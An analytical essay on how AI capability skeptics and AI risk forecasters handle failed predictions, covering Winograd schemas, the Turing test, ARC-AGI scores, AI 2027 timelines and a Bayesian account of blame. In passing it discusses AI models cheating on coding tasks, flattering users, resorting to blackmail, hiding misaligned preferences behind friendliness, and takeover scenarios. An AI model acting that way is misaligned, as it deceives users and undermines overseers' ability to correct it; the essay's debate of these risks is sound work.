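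In the same book, Hofstadter had scorned the idea that a cheap machine might soon produce pieces that Chopin could have written. During the 1990s, a program by the composer David Cope produced imitation Chopin that fooled trained listeners, and Hofstadter gave lectures about how much this disturbed him. Someone interested only in protecting human dignity would have kept quiet about it.

### The Winograd schemas

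In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published an example of how much knowledge it takes to understand a pronoun. City councilmen refused some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Readers assume that "they" are the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers assume that "they" are the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Bender, who uses a version about police and protestors, points out that a translator into French has to decide which group "they" refers to, because French needs a different pronoun for each.

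Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 that such pairs of sentences could replace the Turing test, and he developed the idea with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern the next year. They wanted questions whose answers would be "obvious to the human reader" but which a program could not easily answer by counting which words occur together. They thought that answering such questions correctly would very probably be sufficient to show what people call thinking when a person does it.

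At a 2016 contest, the best program got 58 percent of the pronouns right. Guessing would have got about 45 percent right, and the organisers wanted 90. Three years later, language models passed 90 percent on the standard collection of 273 questions.

Davis and Morgenstern conceded the point in the title of a 2022 paper with Marcus and two others, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They wrote that systems had "achieved better than 90% accuracy", but that this did not show common sense, because the sentences had turned out to be a poor test of it.

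Other researchers had found independent reasons to believe that this was not just an excuse. In one of the questions, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can answer correctly by using the fact that people write about repairing roofs more often than about repairing trees. Roughly one question in seven had a giveaway of this kind. In 2019 a team at the Allen Institute for AI built a much larger collection, called WinoGrande, and used a program to filter out questions with such giveaways. The best system did noticeably worse on the new questions than on the old ones, getting 79 percent right, against 94 percent for people.

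This case therefore counts as a test found to be poor, as the people who proposed it said themselves. But the diagnosis was about the systems of 2019. By March 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande, closing more than half of the remaining gap with people. Anyone who still attributes success on such questions to lucky word associations needs new evidence. Bender claims more cautiously that programs can approximate the right answers from patterns in text, but that getting them right in general requires understanding. On that view, a high score would not be enough to show understanding, however good the questions were.

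### The Turing test

In the familiar version of Alan Turing's 1950 test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing treated passing as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. He called it a strong objection that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail, but answered that nobody need worry about this if a machine could do well in the test. He forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes.

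In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator talked with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the human. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person fluent in internet slang, and interrogators picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, got 56 percent, too close to half for the difference to mean much. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 got 36 percent. ELIZA, the chatbot from 1966, got 23 percent, and GPT-4o got 21 percent.

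Turing expected interrogators to be wrong only 30 percent of the time, so even 36 percent is a success by his forecast. ELIZA came within seven points of 30 percent. The forecast was undemanding, and five minutes is a short conversation. Whether someone can fairly object to the time limit now depends on when they first raised the issue. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and the two agreed on two-hour interviews. Kapor can fairly say that Jones and Bergen's result doesn't settle the bet. Someone who first objected to the five minutes in 2025 has a weaker case, although the objection might still be right, and researchers can check it by running longer conversations.

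Bender has another reason for rejecting the test. She grants that in 1950 open-ended conversation would have seemed a very good proxy for thinking, but says ELIZA showed that simulating a conversation takes far less than people had supposed. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, expected anyone who saw its simple rules to realise that it understood nothing, and was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender is claiming that the test is poor, on evidence almost sixty years older than Jones and Bergen's result.

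The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block went further, also decades before any machine passed the test. In 1980 Searle called it "unashamedly behavioristic and operationalistic". He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook while people outside pass him questions in Chinese, a language he can't read. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer also just manipulates symbols according to rules, so running a program can't by itself produce understanding. The best-known reply is that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man inside it doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room and still not understand any Chinese.

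In 1981 Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and finds its next line by looking up what the two sides have said so far. It would pass the test, and Block credited it with "the intelligence of a toaster". The example shows that a pass doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But nobody could build the machine, because the list would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Any real machine that passes must be doing something cleverer, so Block can still accept a pass as evidence of intelligence. Searle can't, because he holds that no output of any program is enough.

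Neither of them moved a goalpost in 2025, because they had never accepted the test as sufficient and had explained why when chatbots were still hopeless. Performance was never meant to settle their objection. Searle's version is open to argument, as the reply about the whole room shows, and he accepted that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think. It may still look like an immunizing strategy, since no test score could count against it.

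An objection of this kind makes no predictions about what a machine can do. Searle granted from the start that the room's answers would be perfect, so his argument implies nothing about what a machine will get wrong. Someone who accepts it can say that a program proves a theorem or breaks into a bank without understanding anything, but can't cite that lack of understanding as a reason to expect the program to fail. The argument doesn't support skepticism about AI risk either, since the bank loses the same amount of money whether or not the program understands what it is doing.

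### The octopus

Capability skeptics often want both the principle and the prediction. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as the words themselves, as marks or sounds, and meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the words, so a program that learns only from text has nothing to learn that relation from.

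They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows nothing about islands or people, but is superb at spotting patterns, taps the cable. Eventually it cuts B off and answers A itself. It handles small talk well, and when A announces the invention of a coconut catapult, it can get by with a generally enthusiastic reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on how to make a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus has no idea what A means, and a task like this requires the ability to connect words with things in the world.

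They supported the story with examples from GPT-2, then a fairly recent language model. It produced useless continuations of a message from someone chased by a bear, and it had trouble with sums written out in words, such as three plus five. In their conclusion, they stated a principle but also predicted that the octopus's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who knows what the words are about.

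GPT-3 came out the same year. The writer Gwern Branwen tried Bender and Koller's examples on it and often got sensible answers, including correct sums. Later models give good advice about bears, but GPT-3 is the more useful case because its abilities came almost entirely from predicting text. Companies have since also trained their models on pictures and on people's ratings of answers. Bender and Koller's argument didn't cover such models, because they had allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data included more than form.

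A defender could reasonably reply that the bear may have been a poor test, because the octopus had read only two people's messages, while GPT-3 had read a large part of the internet, including a lot of camping advice. But then Bender and Koller should not have written that solving such tasks requires connecting words with the world. That claim is false if a model can solve them without making the connection.

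None of this refutes the principle, which was about what a learner can get from text. A defender can still hold, like Searle, that a machine may say all the right things without meaning any of them. But the principle does become much less persuasive, because the story convinces readers mostly by having A ask for help and get none. If the octopus had told A how to lash the sticks together and keep the bear at a distance, readers would be much less sure that it had no idea what A meant.

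In her 2026 article on the term "artificial intelligence", Bender writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex than ELIZA, but that fundamentally "they are also only manipulating linguistic form". She says the models seem to understand because people have to imagine what an author was trying to convey to make sense of any text, even when it has no author. She also argues that claims about a model's "reasoning" remain unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its results.

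This is consistent with her position in 2020, so it is not goalpost moving. The octopus argument is mainly an objection that performance was never meant to settle. But in the examples of the bear and the sums, she and Koller did say what a machine without meaning would fail to do. Anyone who now grants that text-trained models can do these things, but still denies that they grasp any meaning, should concede that those predictions were wrong. Without that concession, the charge of goalpost moving would be fair as far as the examples go.

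Bender's article still contains a claim that can be tested by measuring performance. She writes that language technology often runs into a ceiling because it lacks a general model of the world and the ability to reason about it. If that is right, programs should do badly when they have to work out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

### Chollet and the ARC tests

François Chollet has been building tests of nearly that ability since 2019, when he was an engineer at Google and published *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", meaning how much new skill the system gains from a little experience, after allowing for what it already knew. Chollet argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce as much of it as they like with built-in rules or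 enormous amounts of practice. Deep Blue, for example, was extremely skilled at chess but could not have learned draughts.

Because Chollet had already drawn this distinction, he can say that a highly skilled system isn't intelligent without being accused of having only just thought of it. He also turned the distinction into a test with a score, so others can hold him to it. In the test, ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1), a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language and hardly any knowledge.

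GPT-3 scored 0 percent on Chollet's ARC-AGI test in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. In an interview that June, Chollet doubted that making such models larger would be enough. In December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the test's cost limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase" and said that all intuition about AI's capabilities would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

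The concession is generous, but Chollet qualified it by speculating that o3 worked by searching for small programs written in ordinary language, which would make it more than a scaled-up language model. OpenAI staff described it as a language model with extra training by trial and error. Chollet may have been right that scaling alone would not have been enough, but "more than a language model" is a flexible description, and it would have helped if he had said beforehand which systems it covered.

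He also said at the time that passing the test did not make o3 an AGI. He wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, have since released two more. The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March (ARC Prize, 2026). It consists of small games without instructions. Chollet (2026) says the player must explore, work out the goal, model how the game behaves, and plan.

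The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and earlier announcements. The one exception is the early ARC-AGI-2 score, which comes from an Effective Altruism Forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

| Test | Introduced | Early score by a leading model | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | 95.8% |
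| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26% | 100% |

The forum post recommends ARC-AGI-2, and later ARC-AGI-3, as a clear reminder that the leading models "are not AGI, are not close to AGI". This doesn't imply that a high score is sufficient for AGI, so the writer can deny that today's models are AGI without moving a goalpost. But anyone who took a score of 3 percent as a reminder that AGI was far away has to accept that 95.8 percent suggests it is closer.

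In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the test setup, which made the model discard its reasoning between moves. This time the complaint that a test was unsound came from the side that wanted a higher score. OpenAI was able to check the complaint by letting the model keep its reasoning. The same model then finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

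ARC Prize now reports results for both setups. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives newer standard-setup scores of 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2 percent for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter. The adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move, but the standard setup is better for comparing companies. Skeptics who quote only the lower score and enthusiasts who quote only the higher one should both explain their choice.

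Some of ARC Prize's own expectations also failed. Before the launch, it had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed for each level. It expected that even a machine that solved a game would still need far more exploration than a person. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reports its failed expectation next to the result. It also describes how Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation, which is evidence against the idea that such systems can't model an unfamiliar world. Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected. His concession is more convincing because he also changed a prediction: Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he brought forward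 his forecast for AGI.

ARC Prize treated matching people on ARC-AGI-3 as necessary for AGI but not as proof of it, though the test's name suggests that it would be proof and many people have thought so. The team wrote of the gap between people and machines on an early version of the test, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", as quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. At the launch ARC Prize said explicitly that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it had already begun work on a fourth test and planned a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). The best models were scoring below 1 percent when it made both statements. Marcus was therefore agreeing with the test's makers when he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that success on ARC-AGI was impressive but not proof of AGI.

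Chollet revised his position honestly. He stated his general criterion early and kept it, and he admitted when he was wrong about how fast machines would meet a particular test. The weak point is that he and his colleagues design the tests used to decide whether a gap remains, and nobody can say in advance how many tests there will be. But anyone can check their work by giving the same tasks to ordinary people and to machines.

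That check may become harder to apply. ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. Ordinary people could solve the first three tests, but most have never invented anything of note and could not improve a language model. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That definition allows such tasks, since some humans invent things. Chollet's December 2024 criterion fits them less well, because it was about tasks that are easy for ordinary people. If ordinary people also find the new test hard, ARC Prize will have changed its criterion, and it should say so before a machine passes.

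## How people who warn about AI explain outcomes that stay quiet

Just as capability skeptics have had to explain why machines keep passing tests, people who warn about AI have had to explain why the catastrophe they describe hasn't happened. They can say that people prevented it, that it is still to come, or that the danger is already present but hidden. The absence of a catastrophe fits all three explanations, so each needs other evidence.

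Someone who says people prevented a harm has to show that they did something capable of preventing it and, preferably, that things went badly where nobody did. Someone who says the harm is still to come should name a condition that hasn't been met, such as a machine that can do all its makers' research, and say what they would conclude if it were met and nothing happened. Someone who says the danger is hidden needs an observation that would come out differently if there were no danger, because otherwise the claim is an immunizing strategy.

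### GPT-2 and the case for prevention

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of text with several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. Critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

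OpenAI reported that by then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". GPT-2 could do some harm, since researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted it to write propaganda for several extremist ideologies. The staged release would be a natural explanation for the apparent lack of misuse.

It is hard to credit OpenAI's delay in releasing the full-size GPT-2 with preventing harm. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, trained a copy of the model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and put it online. A spammer could have downloaded their copy from then on, and OpenAI's original from November. No flood of machine-written fake news followed either release. A defender could reply that the delay gave people time to prepare, but OpenAI's own software for detecting GPT-2's writing missed about one text in twenty,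 and the company didn't think it accurate enough to use alone.

GPT-2 probably wasn't good enough to be worth using for propaganda. OpenAI said in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably. In May 2024 it reported that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its later, much better models in covert influence campaigns, apparently without gaining much of an audience. The warning was roughly right about the kind of harm, but wrong that GPT-2 would make it practical.

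Miles Brundage, who had worked on GPT-2's release, defended OpenAI's caution in March 2025, after the company described it as out of proportion to the model's apparent power. He said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time, but conceded that, in hindsight, releasing the model immediately would probably have been fine. He was arguing that the decision was sensible given what OpenAI knew, as wearing a seat belt is sensible even on a drive without a crash. He was not claiming that the caution had prevented harm.

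### A forecast whose date moved

People who warn about AI seem to say much more often that the harm is still to come. The best-documented example involves Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that he founded a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and, in the darker of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030.

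That ending depends on when AGI arrives, which the group defines as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have given over the years. Each median is the date by which the forecaster sees an even chance of AGI. The last row of the table comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

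| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

The group announced the postponement openly, if not very prominently. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. On 31 December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presented a new forecasting model under a headline about how much better it was than the old one. The opening paragraph said that the new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, and gave as a main reason that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

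Newspapers then reported that an expert had delayed the end of humanity. AI Futures Project complained that several articles wrongly implied it had been confident about 2027, and that some compared the scenario's date, which had been the single most likely year, with a new median. The most likely year can be well before the median. If Ben usually gets home at six but is sometimes hours late, six is the most likely time, yet the chance that he is home may not reach 50% until half past. The complaint is fair, but the scenario had 2027 in its title when neither Kokotajlo's median nor Lifland's was that early, and AI Futures Project admits that it hadn't reported the old medians very prominently.

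In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that progress on its quantitative measures was roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to about 75 percent. In April the group wrote, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and moved its dates earlier, citing faster progress in coding.

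In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their timelines earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. They say the model was wrong and list possible causes.

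This is a respectable way to say "not yet". The forecasts included probabilities and dates, and the revisions came with reasons and went in both directions. Someone who only wanted to keep a failed prophecy alive would have had little reason to move the date closer.

But all this evidence is about how fast AI is improving, not whether an AI that can do all its makers' research would kill anyone. The forecast could be right about 2027 and wrong about the danger, or the other way round. Someone who changes only the date is still making the same claim about the danger, and the arrival of such an AI would confirm only the timing.

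How much the lack of a catastrophe so far should count against someone who warns about AI depends on what they predicted. Suppose Priya said in 2025 that there was a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2026. The probability of a quiet outcome was 95 percent if she was right and 100 percent if there was no danger. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05 in favour of no danger, so Priya has little to explain. If she had said 90 percent, a quiet outcome would be ten times as probable if there was no danger as if she was right, and she would have a great deal to explain.

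El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, gives the quiet much more weight. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. El Louadi points out that sixty years later nobody had observed this or any of the other steps that lead to catastrophe in the usual argument. He concludes that people should become more skeptical of near-term catastrophe.

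We learn very little from most of those sixty years, because no machine came close to being able to do AI research. The recent years are more informative, but less than a year after El Louadi wrote, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research considerably. That is still some way from a machine that keeps redesigning itself without help, but it does show that at least one of the steps was missing partly because it was too early.

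Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, say that companies are not on track to make an automated researcher safe, and they call for an urgent pause or slowdown. They don't claim that their warning worked. People who say that nobody is listening can't consistently credit their warnings for quiet outcomes. This weakens the usual comparison with the Year 2000 bug, which had a fixed date and a large repair programme. Even with GPT-2, where a company did hold something back because of a warning, Brundage didn't say that this had averted a disaster. A systematic count of warners' statements might find more claims that warnings prevented harm, but such claims don't appear to be warners' main explanation for quiet outcomes.

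The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. If governments did so and 2027 passed quietly, the forecasters could reasonably say that their forecast hadn't been tested, and somebody would probably say that the slowdown had prevented a catastrophe. But the slowdown would be public, so others could check whether it had been large enough to matter.

### Friendly machines and hidden motives

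Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that training gives an AI preferences that nobody chose and that are very unlikely to match human ones. In their view, an AI much more powerful than people would then kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

Millions of people use chatbots that are polite and helpful, which looks like evidence against warnings about AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that language models are "noisy sources of evidence", because companies train them to imitate people and then to be friendly. A model trained this way will describe itself as friendly whatever is going on inside it. Many different goals could make an AI play a nice character, and Yudkowsky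 and Soares think most of those goals would have terrible results if a powerful AI pursued them.

People who warn about AI don't have to believe that today's chatbots are secretly plotting. A model could be sincerely helpful, in whatever sense a model can be sincere, and still have preferences that lead to helpful behavior only in the situations people have put it in so far. The danger would then be hidden from everybody, including the model.

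The argument is right about what models say about themselves. If training makes friendly words almost certain in either case, the likelihood ratio is close to one, as it was for Anna when her neighbour's doorbell might have been broken. The argument is less convincing about models' behaviour, because people now give them tools and use them in many situations that their training didn't cover. Preferences that merely overlap with helpfulness ought to lead to unhelpful behaviour in some of those situations.

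### The charge of unfalsifiability

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have a commercial interest in this debate because they founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term aim is to make it possible to automate all valuable work. Yudkowsky and Soares also earn their living from their side of the argument, so these interests don't help much in deciding who is right.

1. Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory about what current training methods produce, so it should imply something testable about current models.
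2. It most naturally implies that people would catch models plotting to kill everyone. Millions of people use these models every day, and this rarely if ever happens.
3. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss that evidence because friendly behaviour could come from many different goals. But this is true of anybody's behaviour. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be generous, or could be trying to poison everyone. Without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning theory is implausible.
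4. The misbehaviour that they cite as evidence of "alien drives" is human. Their examples include models that cheat on coding tasks, flatter their users or resort to blackmail, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Such behaviour is also rare.
5. Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them friendly, yet they have consistently said that the new evidence was compatible with their theory.

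Barnett and colleagues conclude that the theory only ever explains things afterwards, and that its methods are closer to theology than to science.

The cookie comparison leaves out the chatbot's training. Suppose the office gives a bonus to everyone who bakes and fires everyone who doesn't. Cookies would then be very weak evidence of a coworker's generosity, and a friendly chatbot is in roughly the same position because its training rewards friendliness. But the cookies still wouldn't be evidence that the coworker wanted to poison anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that friendliness is weak evidence of good motives, and Barnett and colleagues are right that believing in bad motives requires some other evidence.

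The complaint about past predictions is plausible but thinly documented. Barnett and colleagues don't quote an earlier statement by Yudkowsky or Soares that is contradicted by friendly chatbots. Goalpost moving would require that the two have reinterpreted their old claims, and Barnett and colleagues leave open whether they have or whether those claims were always vague enough to fit anything.

### Which replies hold

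Some reply that the theory's most important claims concern only systems more capable than today's. S.K., a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that no known model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model with the goal of taking over would gain nothing by trying. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable.

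This is a good explanation of why no AI has tried to kill everyone, and it refutes the claim that the theory predicts such attempts by now. But the theory should still make some predictions about weaker systems. Barnett and colleagues had already agreed that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

The disagreement is about the transition to AI that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI has that ability and a time after, and say that safety methods must work on the first try after the change. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period, in which AIs would be like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily conquer the world. During that period, people would see AIs resist control in some circumstances and could correct the problem.

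S.K. answers with the plot of *AI 2027*, in which the developers fail to notice that one generation of AI has gone wrong before it helps to build the next. That could happen. But the theory that every dangerous AI will wait until it is sure to win is true only if all of them judge their own chances well. Some should misjudge and cause trouble too early, and the AI agents that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 may be examples.

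Anyone who says that current models are too weak to be informative has to apply that standard to all results. If a model's cheating supports the theory, a model that doesn't cheat must count against it, at least slightly.

Another reply is that arguments need not be empirical. The same forum reader said that if a future system logically implies certain risks, it is silly to respond that there is no empirical evidence. This is correct but incomplete. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a load nobody has ever put on it, but we trust the calculation because people have tested a lot of steel.

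Evolution is the closest thing to tested evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, and it produced people who love ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. They expect training to produce equally unexpected preferences in AI. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only adjust genes, which contain none of what a brain learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like upbringing, which is fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

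Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum answered this well by pointing out that developers adjust the whole network only through a simple scoring rule and a standard update procedure, both of which would easily fit into DNA. Being able to change every connection doesn't help developers much if they don't know which changes would produce kindness. But they can see what a model does and retrain it, and their products have become much more obedient over successive versions.

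Neither analogy is strong enough to settle the matter. The reply therefore refutes the claim that a danger without precedent can't be real. But it doesn't justify the near certainty in the book's title, because it rests on a premise that people who know the subject well dispute.

The remaining reply is that the theory predicted behaviours that people have since seen. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their list of misbehaving models looks "just like" what their theory predicts. A successful prediction supports a theory to the extent that rival views made the observation less likely, and some of these observations were not very surprising. As a commenter under Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out, researchers reported in 1998 that a simulated cyclist had learned to ride in circles because they rewarded it for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away. In 2004 others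 described a Lego robot that was meant to follow a track but shuffled back and forth along one straight stretch. Anyone who knew this work could have predicted that later systems would exploit badly designed rewards, whether or not they expected AI to end the world.

Still, the examples are some evidence, because someone who thought that such faults would disappear as AI became more intelligent should have been surprised to find capable models cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues' own explanation, that the misbehaviour is human, is also suspiciously flexible. People have done nearly everything, so almost any bad behaviour by a machine will resemble something a person once did. S.K. objects that hardly any ordinary person would start calling himself MechaHitler because of a badly worded instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

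Another commenter thought it didn't matter whether the drives were alien, since one superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough. That may be true, but it is a different argument for the same warning, made without the claim that Yudkowsky and Soares were defending.

S.K.'s best example of an alien drive is an obsession with spirals. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona preoccupied with them and got users to post messages about it on Reddit, and S.K. says that some of Anthropic's Claude models share the interest. This obsession is hard to describe as a common human vice. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict", so their theory couldn't have predicted spirals and would have fitted an obsession with triangles equally well.

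## Whether the two explanations have the same structure

When a machine passes a test that a capability skeptic expected it to fail, the skeptic can say the test was flawed. Someone who warned that a disaster would happen can likewise say, when it doesn't, that precautions prevented it. Both keep their core belief, the claim they mainly care about, and give up an auxiliary assumption instead.

| | Capability skeptic | Warner |
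|---|---|---|
| Core belief | The machine lacks the trait | The danger is real |
| Unwelcome observation | The machine passes a test for the trait | The harm does not occur |
| Auxiliary assumption that takes the blame | The test was sound | Nobody would stop the harm |
| Resulting explanation | "The test was poor" | "The precautions worked" |

The logic is the same in both columns. In each, two beliefs together led to a prediction that failed. As Pierre Duhem wrote about physics a century ago, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

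Probability theory offers a way to divide the blame. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses it to explain why people's beliefs survive so much bad news. He takes a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which covers the simplest case, where the observation is impossible if the core belief and the auxiliary assumption are both true, and certain otherwise:

new probability of the core belief = old probability × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − s × old probability)

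Here s is the probability of the auxiliary assumption if the core belief is true. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the core belief and 50 percent sure of the auxiliary assumption should be 82 percent sure of the core belief after the prediction fails. If they were also 90 percent sure of the auxiliary assumption, they should drop to 47 percent. A failed prediction can therefore leave a strong core belief only slightly weaker if the auxiliary assumption was doubtful to begin with. But confidence in the core belief should always fall somewhat, unless the person was already certain of it or gave the auxiliary assumption no chance.

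This is more lenient than Popper's rule against ad hoc rescues. Gershman uses "ad hoc" only as a label for an explanation that was improbable beforehand but makes the observation very likely, and he judges the explanation by those two probabilities alone. He also argues that resisting contrary evidence doesn't by itself show that someone is irrational, since a perfect reasoner with the same starting beliefs would resist it too.

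### What a passed test costs a skeptic

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a new machine has common sense. She is 80 percent confident that a test for it is sound, meaning that all machines with common sense pass and no others do. If the test is unsound, a machine has a 30 percent chance of passing, whether or not it has common sense. The numbers are invented, but the model is standard. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* describes scientific instruments in the same way, as either fully reliable or no better than a random device.

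The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 10,000 imaginary cases that match Nadia's beliefs.

| Does the machine have the trait? | Is the test sound? | Cases | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 80 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 6 |
| No | Yes | 7,920 | 0 |
| No | No | 1,980 | 594 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 680 |

The machine passes in 680 cases and has the trait in 86 of them, so after a pass Nadia should raise her belief in the trait from 1 percent to 12.6 percent. The test is sound in 80 of the 680, so her confidence in it should fall from 80 percent to 12 percent. The machine passes with probability 0.86 if it has the trait and 0.06 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 14.3.

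Nadia trusted the test before the machine passed it, and now she says it was probably a bad test. This follows from her numbers, even though it sounds like an excuse, because she was even more confident that the machine lacked common sense. But by the same numbers, the machine is now more than twelve times as likely to have common sense as she used to think, so she would be ignoring the evidence if she still said 1 percent.

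How much a pass raises the probability of the trait also depends on how well the excuse explains the pass. If an unsound test were so easy that every machine passed it, a pass would raise that probability to only 4.8 percent. Skeptics therefore have a stronger case if they name a flaw that would make a pass almost certain than if they say only that tests are unreliable. People seem drawn to such explanations. Gershman cites an experiment in which four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time and concluded that something hidden was blocking it.

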